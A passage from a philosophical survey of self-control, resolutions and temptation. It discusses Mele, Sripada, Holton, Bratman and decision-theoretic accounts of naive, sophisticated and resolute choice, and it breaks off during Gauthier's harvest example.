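Alfred Mele argued in *Irrationality* (1987) that Davidson tied wanting too closely to judging. According to Haas's *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020), Mele thinks a desire's strength depends partly on the person's other motivations, which can strengthen or weaken it, and partly on her attention and how vividly she represents what she wants. The smell of bacon can strengthen a man's desire for a cheeseburger even if his other motivations for and against eating it stay the same.

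Attention and vividness need not follow a person's view of what is best. The woman's manager is sitting across the table, while her pension is thirty years away. She may therefore be more strongly motivated to resign even though she judges, without qualification, that she should stay. Mele still accepts a qualified version of the claim that people do what they most want, so on his account a strong enough urge can lead a person to act against her judgment.

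One objection to this view is that "strongest desire" means only "the desire the person acted on". Whether the woman resigns or stays, the theorist says that her desire to do so was stronger. No behaviour could prove him wrong, and he would not have explained why she made her choice.

In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) offers a way to answer this complaint by treating a desire as a disposition to act. Dispositions come in degrees, so one vase can be more fragile than another even if nobody drops either. A desire disposes a person to act by drawing her attention to its object, making the object seem more appealing and acting more directly on the processes that select actions. Researchers could in principle measure these effects before she acts and use them to predict what she will do, and the prediction could turn out to be false.

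So the idea of a strongest desire isn't empty, although particular uses of it often are. If one desire holds the woman's attention while the other has more effect on which action she selects, a theorist needs a common measure to combine the two effects. If he instead waits to see which desire she acts on and calls that one the strongest, his claim is empty again.

### Value as a common currency

Sripada later proposed such a measure. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) summarizes the "valuationist" model he published in 2025. According to this model, people act on representations of value that they consult at each decision, and their intentions explain little of what they do. The model draws on reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents use rewards to learn which actions to take.

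The slides for Sripada's talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* describe an agent whose reward function fixes what it seeks for its own sake. The agent learns from experience to assign each action a value, which is a prediction of how much reward will eventually follow. If its reward function ranks cheese above grapes, it may end up with grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where each one is, but it cannot knowingly and competently choose them over cheese. If people are like this, an urge can affect a choice only by changing the values they compare or by leading them into a mistake.

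In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defends the idea that people compare very different goods on one scale. The scale has to show both which option is better and by how much. A person may value an option's features separately and then combine those values. A good's contribution to the option's value can also depend on how much of it she already has. For instance, people value a certain level of hydration most, so a glass of water is worth more to someone who is dehydrated. Thirst could therefore raise the value of a drink for an hour without changing what the person cares about.

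Assembling these values takes time. In multi-attribute decision field theory, one of the models Sripada uses, a person's attention moves partly at random between the features of her options. Each time it settles on a feature, she compares the options on that feature, and the advantages add up until one option reaches a threshold. The model explains a finding about job candidates. Suppose people are evenly divided between one candidate with a good personality and another with a good work ethic. Adding a third candidate much like the first roughly halves the first's share of the choices but hardly affects the second's. The two similar candidates split the gains when attention turns to personality, while the hard worker still gets all the gains from work ethic.

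The woman's preference shifts toward resigning when she attends to the humiliation and toward staying when she attends to the mortgage. Anger that kept her attention on the humiliation could bring resigning to the threshold before the mortgage had counted for much. She would not have to treat her anger as a reason, or even notice it. This is an application of the model, not an experimental result, but it describes how a brief urge could influence a decision.

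Deliberation is part of this process of assembling values, but a person also has to decide whether to deliberate at all. Sripada accepts that the brain contains several systems for guiding action. One that predicts consequences might give one option 12 units of value and another 4, while one that has learned a routine might only select the second. These outputs are not on the same scale. Sripada suggests that the person instead values each system as a source of advice, based on how accurate, fast and effortful it has been, and deliberates when the gain in accuracy is worth the time and effort.

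He cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in support. When accuracy earned people more, they relied more on the system that predicts consequences, but only in settings where using it made them more accurate. If they had simply been in the habit of thinking harder when more was at stake, they would have relied on it more in both kinds of setting. These were laboratory tasks, not situations that provoke anger. Still, if people make the same kind of calculation when angry, an urge could affect it by making a minute's thought seem not worth the effort.

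### Doubts about a single scale

Brain scans give the theory some support, since activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and many other goods. In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) consider the alternative that the brain neither represents nor uses value on a common scale, even though the activity of many neurons varies with value. As Sripada reports their argument, some learning methods adjust a tendency to act without calculating what each action is worth. For example, a player of rock, paper, scissors can learn to make each move a third of the time, and these tendencies are not estimates of the moves' values.

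Sripada replies that such a player has still used the total reward from past games to adjust the tendencies. On this account, value has a role in learning, but people may not consult values when they choose. Someone who has learned to walk out of arguments might walk out of this one without valuing walking out. Her strongest motivation would then be her strongest learned tendency. Sripada also concedes that people who use mental shortcuts don't choose directly on the basis of value, and that the evidence as a whole is not decisive.

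Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the single scale. They propose that people can compare options only with respect to particular "covering values", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. Over the weekend, the woman might compare staying and leaving by how secure each would make her, and on Tuesday by how well each would preserve her self-respect. There may be no fact about which desire is stronger overall. The urge would have changed the value she used to compare the options, so it would be misleading to describe her desires as two forces pushing against each other.

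*Beyond Deliberation* objects that the valuationist model leaves out intentions. Once a person intends to do something, she tends to drop incompatible options before she works out their value. A process that screened options only by their value could not do this, because she might value an excluded option very highly. If the woman's intention to stay works this way, the value she places on resigning can't affect her decision unless the urge first makes her consider resigning again.

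*On Valence* (2023), by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, concerns valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of desires, emotions and moods. Many researchers now regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions. In *Pleasure and Desire*, about his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers adds that common-sense explanations of action miss how widely pleasure and displeasure affect decisions. On this view, the urge to resign would sway the woman through how good it feels to imagine leaving and how bad it feels to stay in the room.

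Carruthers compares two theories of valence. On the first, it is a kind of command, such as "more of this!" On the second, which he favours, it represents something as good or bad for the creature, in the sense of adaptive value. If he is right, the woman's urge can be mistaken, because leaving may feel good when it is bad for her. A command to leave, by contrast, could be unwise but not false. Sripada defines value by its effect on choice and leaves open how it relates to felt pleasure, so his account fits more easily with urges that bring no pleasure, such as that of Quinn's man with the radios.

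### How anyone could resist the strongest desire

If people always act on their strongest desire, it is hard to see how they could resist it while it is strongest. Philosophers call this the puzzle of synchronic self-control, meaning resistance to a desire while it is active. The puzzle doesn't arise for someone who avoids a restaurant because she knows she would be tempted there, since she acts before the desire appears.

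Sripada illustrates this view with Sally, who is on a diet when a waiter brings round the desserts. Willpower seems to play no role in what she does. If she most wants to eat key lime pie, she will eat it and won't be motivated to stop herself. If she most wants to stay on her diet, she will stay on it without needing willpower.

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith accept that nobody can intentionally resist her strongest desire. In their example, Frog and Toad, characters in a children's story, can't stop eating cookies. It may occur to them that the cookies are lumps of fat, and this thought may weaken their desire. Frog and Toad then control themselves through a disposition to have such thoughts, without needing to act. People probably do escape many temptations this way. But as Sripada objects, resisting often feels like something people do with effort, and they urge themselves to keep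 it up.

Mele argues that people can act to resist a desire even while it is their strongest. His character Ian is watching golf on television although he thinks he should be painting his shed. He orders himself to get up, and he does. Ian's desire to watch is stronger than his desire to paint, but he can give the order while he watches, so the order competes only with his weak desire not to give it. Sripada replies that this makes self-control something extra people do while they are already giving in. Haas thinks Sripada somewhat overstates the point, but agrees that Mele cannot explain resistance that goes on for several minutes while the desire remains strongest.

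Sripada's example of such resistance is Mike, who has feared dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. He is on his boss's sofa, hoping to lead a new project, when her Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. He wants to run more than anything, but he judges that running would make a scene, and he stays put with great difficulty until she takes the dog away.

To explain this, Sripada divides motivation between a deliberative system, which produces desires in line with a person's practical judgments, and an emotional system, which covers fear, anger, hunger and cravings. Only the deliberative system can start an exercise of willpower. Mike's fear is stronger than any of his other desires, but it plays no part in determining whether he tries to control it. His strongest desire within the deliberative system is to resist, and that is enough for him to begin exercising willpower.

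A critic may say that Mike's desire to stay was then the stronger one, since willpower supported it. Sripada answers that when a man uses a forklift to raise a heavy load, the power to lift it belongs to the forklift, not to his desire. He also imagines that someone secretly gives Sally a pill that weakens her self-control. She resists the pie on Monday but fails on Tuesday, after taking the pill, though her desires are exactly the same. It would be strange to say that she wanted to keep to her diet less on Tuesday.

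This shows that the result of a struggle can depend on more than the strength of the desires in it. But Sripada counts several things as willpower, including weakening a desire and stopping it from leading to action. If Mike weakens his fear until another desire is stronger, he still acts on his strongest desire, even though it wasn't the strongest when he started resisting. The clear exceptions to acting on the strongest desire are cases in which a person blocks that desire while it keeps its full strength. Sripada's examples include a person who stops himself scratching a terrible itch and volunteers who hold an arm in freezing water for as long as they can. But nobody has shown that the desire to scratch, or to pull the arm out, stays stronger than its rivals throughout.

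Haas denies that people can resist their strongest desire. Drawing on research on decision-making, she argues that people have at least three systems for guiding action: a hardwired one that approaches rewards and avoids threats, a deliberative one that compares possible futures, and a habitual one that repeats what has worked. Experimenters can tell habit from deliberation by making a reward less attractive, for instance by overfeeding the subject. A subject who keeps working for the food is acting from habit.

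On Haas's account, each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation will be. The one with the highest expected accuracy takes over, and the person tries to do whatever it values most. The other systems drop out, so they cannot stop her. Haas objects that Sripada's 2012 account has no such rule for settling conflicts, so Sally might decide both to eat the pie and not to eat it. Sripada's 2026 proposal, on which people weigh up which system to follow, partly supplies such a rule.

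Haas allows that people can control *very strong* desires, which seems to be most of what people want from willpower. Part of her disagreement with Sripada is therefore about the word "strongest", which she reserves for what the winning system values most. But if Mike's fear lost the contest and dropped out, it is unclear why he still wants so badly to run while the dog is pawing at him. Haas also acknowledges rival theories of how the systems interact, so her argument shows only that full synchronic self-control conflicts with one well-supported model, not that it is impossible.

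A more sceptical answer is that the puzzle misdescribes people who resist, because a tempted person need not most desire to give in. Altehenger (2021), in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, names Neil Sinhababu among those who hold this view. Hume's distinction makes it plausible. Mike's fear is the most violent thing he feels, but his calmer desire to impress his boss may be stronger, and sitting still may take effort because he is acting against a violent feeling. But if the only evidence that the calmer desire was stronger is that he stayed on the sofa, the sceptic is again using "strongest" to mean "acted on". The sceptic also has to explain Sally's pill, perhaps by saying that it deprived her of a means of acting on her desire without changing the desire's strength.

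The sceptical answer is the simplest account of many ordinary temptations, in which a person feels a sharp urge and carries on without much trouble. Sripada's account better explains long, exhausting struggles. Choosing between them would require a way to measure the strength of competing desires that did not depend on which one the person acted on.

### Whether the person has any part to play

Jay Wallace objects to the whole approach, which he calls the "hydraulic model". As Altehenger explains, Wallace thinks it makes acting on one's judgment a fortunate coincidence. The woman judges that she should stay, and then she either finds that she most wants to stay or finds that she doesn't. Self-control doesn't help, in his view, because her attempt to control herself either just happens or comes from another desire that she simply finds in herself. He proposes instead that people have a capacity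 for choice that their desires don't constrain at all.

Altehenger defends the hydraulic model by combining it with Sripada's divided mind. A person can act on her judgment, even when her strongest desire initially opposed it, by reinterpreting what tempts her, turning her attention elsewhere or suppressing the impulse directly. On Sripada's account, the desire to do these things normally comes from the judgment, so it is no coincidence that the two agree. Wallace could still object that the woman did not choose to have a mind that works this way, but this would count equally against the capacity he proposes, since nobody chooses to have that either.

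This defence helps only someone who gets as far as making a judgment. Sripada describes a man called Mack, who sees a Labrador coming down the street and runs before thinking. If he had thought for a moment, he would have decided to control his fear and tried to do so. The woman could resign in the same way, before asking herself whether she should.

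## The view that plans and resolutions protect a decision

The woman did ask herself at the weekend whether she should resign, and she decided to stay. If that decision still stands on Tuesday, she doesn't have to judge the matter again while she is angry. Michael Bratman and Richard Holton think this is much of why deciding in advance is useful.

### What an intention does

Like most philosophers of action, Bratman rejects Davidson's early reduction of intentions to desires and beliefs. Bratman (2017) says in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that plans settle practical questions, pose further problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Once the woman intends to stay, she has new problems, such as how to spend less time alone with her manager. Moving to another department is a possible solution, but taking six months off to travel is not, because it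 conflicts with the plan.

An intention is of little use if a person reopens it whenever her mood changes. People have limited time for thinking, and others rely on their plans, so Bratman holds that intentions should resist reconsideration. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes a two-tier way of working out how much. The first step is to ask which habits of keeping or reopening decisions would best serve a person's ends, and the second is to judge a particular refusal to reconsider by whether it comes from such a habit. Another hour's thought might have improved someone's holiday plans, but she was still reasonable not to spend it if rethinking such plans usually isn't worth the effort.

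### Resolutions and changes of judgment

Holton's essay *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes a resolution as an intention that serves partly to defeat contrary inclinations the person fears she may develop. The woman makes a resolution if she tells herself on Sunday that she won't resign this month, however badly her manager behaves. Holton's later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) analyses a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected.

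In a review article on *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ferrero (2012) argues that most intentions are already resolutions, because anyone who plans assumes, even without thinking about it, that laziness or a change of mood may get in the way. If Ferrero is right, the woman's ordinary decision to stay may have the same protection as a solemn vow.

Holton uses resolutions to separate weakness of will from akrasia. A man who thinks he should give up meat, but eats it and has never intended to stop, is akratic. Holton would call him weak-willed only if he kept resolving to stop and kept giving in. A person can also be weak-willed without being akratic, because temptation may change her judgment before she acts.

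*Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) explains that Holton thinks temptation normally produces judgment shift, so a smoker who breaks her resolution has typically come to think that smoking this cigarette is best. On his account, she first notices that she is likely to give in. Expecting to do something while believing that she shouldn't causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and she removes it by changing the belief.

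Ferrero points out that the experiments Holton cites support the shift in judgment but not this explanation of it. Temptation might change her judgment by drawing her attention to the attractions of smoking. Holton also doesn't explain why she would give up her view of what is best, when she could remove the discomfort by no longer expecting to give in.

On either explanation, reconsidering a decision while tempted is risky. If the woman asks herself on Tuesday whether to stay, her anger will affect the answer. She might go carefully through the arguments and sincerely conclude that she should leave, without feeling that she was giving in. Holton compares suspending a resolution to unbolting a sluice gate in order to feel the force of the water, and then being unable to hold it back. If she leaves the question closed, she does no new deliberating that the urge could distort.

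This makes Korsgaard's advice to step back from an impulse riskier than it sounds. The woman can ask whether her anger is a reason to resign without reconsidering whether to keep her job, but during a meeting she could easily slip from the first question to the second.

### Three explanations of resolve

Holton asks how people manage to keep a resolution in the face of a strong desire. The simplest explanation uses only beliefs and desires. Holton imagines a smoker who would rather give up for good soon than carry on. But whenever someone offers her a cigarette, she would rather smoke it than resist. She can apparently have both, since smoking this cigarette is compatible with giving up soon. But if she always acts on her strongest desire, she will smoke this one and then the next, and never stop, even if she wants to give up more than she wants any particular cigarette.

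A defender of this explanation can suppose that the smoker also has a strong desire to keep her resolutions. If she resolves to stop on 1 March, smoking that day and stopping later would break her resolution, so her desire to keep it may outweigh her desire for the cigarette.

Alternatively, the defender can give her two further beliefs, which Holton names Effective and Necessary:

- **Effective:** if she resists this cigarette, she will give up for good.
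- **Necessary:** if she doesn't resist this cigarette, she won't give up for good.

If she did not believe Effective, she would see no use in resisting, and if she did not believe Necessary, she could still expect to smoke now and give up later. Holton doubts that a reasonable smoker would believe both. Refusing the first cigarette is fairly easy but the following weeks may be harder, which counts against Effective. The fact that many people give up only after several attempts counts against Necessary.

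Holton's main objection is that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle that people win by making an effort, rather than like one desire turning out to be stronger than another. He adds that people's blood pressure and pulse rise when they act against their inclinations. He admits that choosing from a long and attractive menu can also feel like a struggle, but replies that people who break a resolution may feel shame or guilt, which is quite unlike regretting a dish they didn't order.

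This reply is weak, because a smoker who strongly wanted to keep her resolutions would also feel ashamed of breaking one. The effort doesn't settle the matter either, since Hume's distinction between calm and violent passions can explain it.

Another explanation adds intentions to beliefs and desires. An intention can move someone after the desire that led to it has gone, so the smoker might refuse a cigarette because she resolved to, even if at that moment she has no desire to quit. On this account, she still acts on whichever desire or intention is strongest.

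Holton prefers to treat willpower as a separate faculty, whose strength can vary while a person's desires and intentions stay the same. Reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when depressed, anxious or tired, and these states also make people worse at keeping resolutions about smoking, food and exercise. Holton thinks it is simpler to suppose that tiredness weakens a single ability people use to keep all their resolutions than that it strengthens every craving at once or weakens every resolution. He also cites experiments suggesting that willpower weakens with use, though other psychologists have questioned this.

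Bad moods make dieters want to eat more, but they tend to make people who aren't dieting want to eat less. Holton infers that the mood affects the resolution and not the appetite. This is a problem for an explanation based only on beliefs and desires, but someone who adds intentions can accept it without also adding willpower.

People don't always use the willpower they have. Holton describes resolving not to drink wine with dinner, knowing that he could resist, and having some anyway. A critic may say that willpower then makes no difference to the theory, because a person will use it only if that is what she most wants to do. Holton replies that how fast someone runs a mile depends on the state of her body as well as on how much she wants to run it fast. Similarly, if her willpower is strong enough, even a weak desire to be resolute may keep her resolution in place.

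Sripada makes a similar point when he compares willpower to a forklift, but in his cases willpower serves a judgment the person still holds. Holton is more concerned with people whose judgment would change if they reconsidered.

### Remembering a decision without reopening it

Holton suggests that people exercise willpower mainly by refusing to reconsider their resolutions. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it, even if the person ends up keeping it, while rehearsing it only means reminding herself of it and perhaps of her reasons for it. The woman rehearses her resolution if she thinks "I decided this on Sunday" and goes on listening to her manager.

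Someone who has resolved to give up smoking probably couldn't keep the resolution by never thinking about it. She has to notice when she picks up a cigarette, and people who try to suppress a thought tend to have it more often. Hardly anyone can obey an instruction not to think of the number two, though most people can easily obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication, because multiplying requires several steps in the right order.

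Holton thinks that revising a resolution is usually more like the multiplication. The woman may not be able to keep the thought of resigning from occurring to her, but she can avoid counting her savings and composing the letter. Holton finds similar advice in Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who thought that a person sins by dwelling on an evil thought, not simply by having it.

Holton also draws on the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie immediately or two if they waited. The children were worse at waiting when they could see the cookies, even if the cookies in view were the two they would get for waiting. Holton takes this to show that seeing the cookies made them reconsider, but it might have made them want a cookie more. He acknowledges that the experiments on tired willpower provide no evidence that willpower works by blocking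 reconsideration.

Ferrero asks what makes a tempted person reopen the question. The temptation might draw her attention to something she overlooked, or suggest that her earlier reasoning went wrong. She would need a different defence in each case. If the woman had written down her reasons on Sunday, she could reread them to reassure herself that she had already considered her manager's temper, but they might not help much against an urge that didn't depend on any new consideration.

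Ferrero also finds an inconsistency in Holton's account of addiction. Holton thinks that an addict typically still judges that she shouldn't take the drug, while her desire for it no longer follows her judgment. Yet he says that she resists much as other people do, by refusing to reconsider. If her judgment isn't likely to shift, it is unclear how refusing to reconsider would help her.

### Whether temptation reaches the resolution too

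Suppose a dieter intends not to eat doughnuts and also intends not to reconsider. Liberman asks why the smell of a doughnut should threaten only the intention not to eat it. The philosophers Sarah Paul and John Maier had raised similar doubts. Paul argues that temptation already brings a proposal to mind, which seems enough to raise the question of whether to accept it.

Liberman turns this doubt into a detailed argument. It relies on the principle that if someone seems to have a reason to pursue an end, she seems to have an equally strong reason to take the only rational means to it. The argument then runs as follows:

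1. Temptation makes it seem to the dieter that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. She can make sense of eating it only if she does so intentionally, so she also seems to have a reason to intend to eat it.
3. She can't rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention to abstain.
4. She can't rationally give up that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
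5. It would be irrational to reconsider while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention not to reconsider.
6. She can't rationally give up that intention without reconsidering it either, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider the whole resolution.

Liberman accepts that people sometimes keep their resolutions. She argues only that the additional intention gives no reliable protection, since the same temptation threatens it just as much. Appealing to willpower doesn't solve this problem, because there is no reason to expect a dieter to have more willpower for keeping one intention than the other.

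The argument shows what would seem reasonable to the dieter if she followed it through, but she may not. Holton can say that willpower is stopping before the next step, as people do when they choose not to work out a long multiplication. Liberman is still right that an intention not to reconsider doesn't explain how the dieter manages to stop.

Liberman proposes that a resolution consists of an intention and a *desire* not to reconsider it. It is irrational to do something while intending not to do it, but people often act rationally against their desires. Someone who wants to spend the day at the beach, for example, can rationally go to work. So the dieter can have an apparent reason to reconsider her resolution without having an apparent reason to give up her desire not to reconsider it, and the argument stops after step 4. The proposal also explains why some resolutions are stronger than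 others, since desires vary in strength.

But the feature that protects the desire not to reconsider also makes it a weaker barrier. If the dieter can rationally reconsider while wanting not to, she may keep the desire and reconsider anyway. In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) objects instead that temptation can weaken this desire just as it weakens others. Liberman thinks the desire has independent support, because the dieter wants to be an effective agent who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that effective people don't follow every plan rigidly. A runner who never departs from her training schedule, for example, is likely to injure herself. Temptation also makes some reasons more prominent than others, so the dieter's interest in being effective may have little influence while the doughnut is in front of her.

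Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't tempted. This may be good advice about how to live, but it comes too late for the woman whose manager has just insulted her.

### Intentions that change in memory

A person's intention may change even if she never reopens the question. *Beyond Deliberation*, the 2026 proposal that criticized Sripada for neglecting intentions, describes a person who decides on a career and never reconsiders. Months later, though she has learned nothing decisive, the plan no longer motivates her as it did. She remembers her disappointments more vividly, and the future she imagined appeals to her less.

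According to the proposal, memory can change an intention between episodes of deliberation in three ways. First, when the brain replays past experiences, it can alter the value the person expects from the plan. Second, the feelings attached to the plan can change, which affects how strongly it motivates the person and how easily it comes to mind. Third, the plan's content can become more abstract. For example, an intention to hold a particular job might turn into an intention to have a certain kind of career, and the person would then consider a similar job elsewhere that her original intention had ruled out.

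As on Sripada's account, the woman deliberates only when it seems worth the effort, and a feeling or a conflict may indicate that it is. If this is right, the urges she resisted in March and April could have made staying slightly less attractive each time she remembered them. Tuesday's urge might then make her reconsider even if it was no stronger than the earlier ones, and she would be wrong to blame the meeting alone. The evidence for these effects comes from research on memory in general, so the proposal is still a conjecture about intentions.

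### When refusing to reconsider is reasonable

A resolution can seem to create a reason that wasn't there before. Holton imagines a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon, but no particular reason to do it today. It seems unreasonable for her to smoke this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but unreasonable to forgo it if she has resolved to stop next week. Yet people surely can't give themselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it. Bratman calls this problem bootstrapping.

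Holton answers that the resolution gives the smoker a reason not to reconsider, which is different from a reason not to smoke. The habit of leaving resolutions alone is reasonable if it generally helps people achieve their long-term goals. If she does reconsider, her earlier resolution is only one consideration among many and may not be enough to stop her from smoking.

In lecture notes titled *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) concludes that it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, judge that it would be rational to revise it, and then keep it anyway. But it can be rational not to reconsider, even if the person would have decided to revise the resolution had she done so. Holton gives the example of someone defending a ship against an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. She could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but she expects other attacks that will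 need her attention, so she plans to fire at the whole arc when the time comes. If she reconsidered then, she might find a better use for her missiles, but it is still reasonable to plan not to reconsider.

Sticking to a resolution can also be stubborn. Holton describes resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If the thirst after a day is far worse than he imagined, continuing for such a trivial reason would show inflexibility rather than strength of will. A person may also revise a resolution without weakness if she comes to think it rested on a false premise, unless she thinks so only because temptation has led her to rationalize. The woman would have to be careful here, because anger could easily convince her that she had misjudged her manager.

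The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder case. Someone offers a person a large sum if she forms the intention to drink a toxin that will make her ill for a day. If she forms it, she gets the money before she is due to drink the toxin, and she keeps the money even if she doesn't drink. Once she has been paid, drinking the toxin can only hurt her. David Gauthier has defended carrying out such plans if forming them was worthwhile, but Bratman thinks it is rational to abandon the intention. Holton agrees that she should abandon it if she reconsiders, but finds it harder to say whether she should reconsider.

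Ginet, in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, suggests how the toxin case differs from an ordinary resolution. Someone who resolves to stop smoking thinks that changing her mind later would be a mistake, so she can hope that she won't reconsider, but someone who intends to drink the toxin knows in advance that changing her mind would be right.

The woman can use Ginet's distinction to test whether she should reconsider. On Sunday she would have regarded resigning over a humiliating remark as a mistake, but she might have wanted to reconsider if her manager asked her to falsify the accounts. Refusing to reconsider in that case would be stubborn. The test is hard to use during the meeting, though. Holton says that not reconsidering has to come from unreflective habit, because someone who is deciding whether to reconsider has already begun to.

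### After the question has been reopened

Many people do reconsider their resolutions. Ferrero argues that Bratman's later work is mainly about whether a resolution can still matter once the habit of not reconsidering it has failed.

Bratman imagines someone who likes wine but also likes to work after dinner, so she has a policy of drinking only one glass. In the middle of dinner, she often ranks a second glass above stopping at one, just this once. Bratman thinks there is still a presumption in favour of her policy, but that her present ranking would normally overcome that presumption. Giving the policy priority merely because she already had it would be what he calls "policy worship".

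Bratman answers that she knows she would regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. People who plan usually identify with how they will see things later, so her expected regret can undermine the authority of her present ranking. In a later article, *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), Bratman ties this significance of regret to what the agent stands for when tempted.

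Holton treats regret as a sign of a substantial mistake in the choice, not as what makes it irrational. Regret can mislead, because if the woman resigned, she might regret it during a frightening first month without pay but be glad of it a year later. Bratman's argument works best when someone knows that her later view will be stable, as the wine drinker does after many similar dinners.

In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) raises a more basic worry about plans, asking whether a person's perspective when she acts should determine what is rational for her at that time. It isn't obvious why the woman's view on Sunday should prevail over her view on Tuesday, when she has to sit through the meeting.

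Bratman replies in a 2005 essay that an attitude's authority depends largely on how it helps organize a person's thought and action over time. The one-glass policy shapes many evenings and the preference for a second glass shapes only this one, so the policy has a stronger claim to represent where the drinker stands. This argument comes close to dismissing the preference because it is brief. A woman who had put up with bullying for ten years as a matter of policy might see clearly one afternoon that she should leave, and the length of time she had held the policy would be a poor reason to distrust that judgment.

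By 2017 Bratman thought this kind of reply was incomplete. He considers someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that once there she will favour drinking heavily and that she would regret it afterwards. Keeping the resolution means acting against her evaluation at the party, but breaking it means losing the continuity that he thinks people need to govern their lives over time. He concedes that it is hard to explain why she should keep the resolution if the only things to consider are the resolution and her present evaluation.

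Bratman therefore adds that she may also have the end of governing her own life over time. If she cares about this enough at the party, keeping the resolution serves something she values then, and she can come to judge that it is better to stop at one drink. The earlier plan would get its authority from her present concerns. Bratman rejects a simpler appeal to steadfastness because he sees little value in mere consistency between what a person thinks at different times. He also allows that other ends may outweigh self-government. For example, a law student who discovers conclusive reasons to switch from criminal law to tort law would be stubborn to keep to her original plan.

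Bratman's argument answers the worry only for people who, when tempted, still have the end of governing their lives over time. If the party also makes the drinker stop caring about that end, the argument gives her no reason to refuse another drink.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou doubts that Bratman's main example of temptation supports his conclusion. She argues that, on one interpretation, the example either isn't clearly a case of giving in to temptation or doesn't require the new kind of explanation he offers. On another, it raises different problems from the ones he describes, and his solution doesn't directly address them.

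If the drinker at the party considers everything and sincerely concludes that a wild evening is worth the hangover, she may simply have changed her mind. If she still thinks that one drink would be better and merely feels drawn to more, her present judgment already supports the resolution. Bratman needs a case between these, in which she judges that drinking more is better but her judgment lacks its usual authority.

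## Whether a passing preference sets the standard for rational choice

Decision theorists face a simpler form of Bratman's problem. They ask which ranking an agent should use to choose when a temptation changes, for half an hour, how she ranks her options.

### The television case

Thoma (2018), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, imagines someone who likes to watch an episode of a television series during her afternoon coffee break. If she watches nothing, she gets all her work done but has a dull break. If she watches one episode, she enjoys the break and still gets her work done. If she watches two, she sees more of the series but doesn't finish her work. Her ranking changes after the first episode and later changes back:

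| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After one episode | Two | One | None |
| After a second episode | One | None | Two |

She makes at most two choices. She first chooses whether to leave the television off or watch one episode. If she watches one, she then chooses whether to stop or watch another.

In decision theory, a preference is any ranking of options, whether a whim or a considered judgment. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, treats changes like the viewer's as judgment shifts, which the agent can predict and which don't depend on new information. So after one episode, the viewer ranks watching the next above her other options, as well as feeling drawn to it.

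A naive agent follows her present ranking and ignores the fact that it will change. She starts the first episode meaning to stop there, but then watches the second. She ends up with the outcome she ranked last at the start and ranks last again afterwards.

A sophisticated agent works backwards from the later choice. She predicts that after one episode she will prefer a second and will watch it, so in practice she can only choose between none and two. She prefers none to two, so she leaves the television off, although she ranks one episode above none at all three times.

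An urge can shape a decision without ever occurring. The sophisticated agent skips the first episode because she believes watching it would give her the urge, so she never feels it that afternoon. A false belief would have had the same effect. The woman with the difficult manager might reason the same way about Tuesday's meeting. She would most like to attend and keep her job, but if she expects to resign once she is there, she might call in sick.

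Thoma describes watching nothing as a way for the viewer to bind herself that involves a sacrifice. That description also depends on her being certain that she will give in. In a review of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, the collection that includes Thoma's chapter, Pettigrew reports Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne's objection that people sometimes resist temptation, so they shouldn't be certain that they will give in and should treat their later choices as uncertain events. Suppose that at the start the viewer values one episode at 10, none at 6 and two at 0. If she thinks she will stop after one with probability *p*, starting is worth 10*p* to her, and she should start if *p* is above 0.6.

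A resolute agent decides at the start to watch one episode and then stops, even though by then she would prefer to watch a second. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The naive and sophisticated agents treat each choice as though it were the first in the tree, considering only which of the remaining outcomes they now prefer. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, which discusses McClennen's work, calls this condition "separability". The resolute agent rejects it and lets her earlier plan affect what she does now. She is the only one of the three who gets the outcome she wanted when the break began.

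### Arguments for keeping the plan

McClennen thinks an agent has good reason to be resolute if she ranks the result of being resolute at least as high as the result of being sophisticated at every point, and higher at some point. The viewer meets this condition, since she always ranks one episode above none. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off, and McClennen applies this idea to one person's successive selves.

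But once the viewer has watched the first episode, she can no longer choose to watch none. She may be glad that she hasn't spent her break staring at the wall, and still ask why that should stop her from watching another, which she now prefers.

Gauthier, who defended carrying out worthwhile plans in the toxin puzzle, answers by assessing whole procedures for deliberating. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he counts an action as rational if it follows from the best procedure. His argument starts from a case of Hume's, in which two farmers would both do better by helping each other with the harvest than by working alone. One farmer's field ripens first, and once his neighbour has helped him, he would do best not to return the favour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

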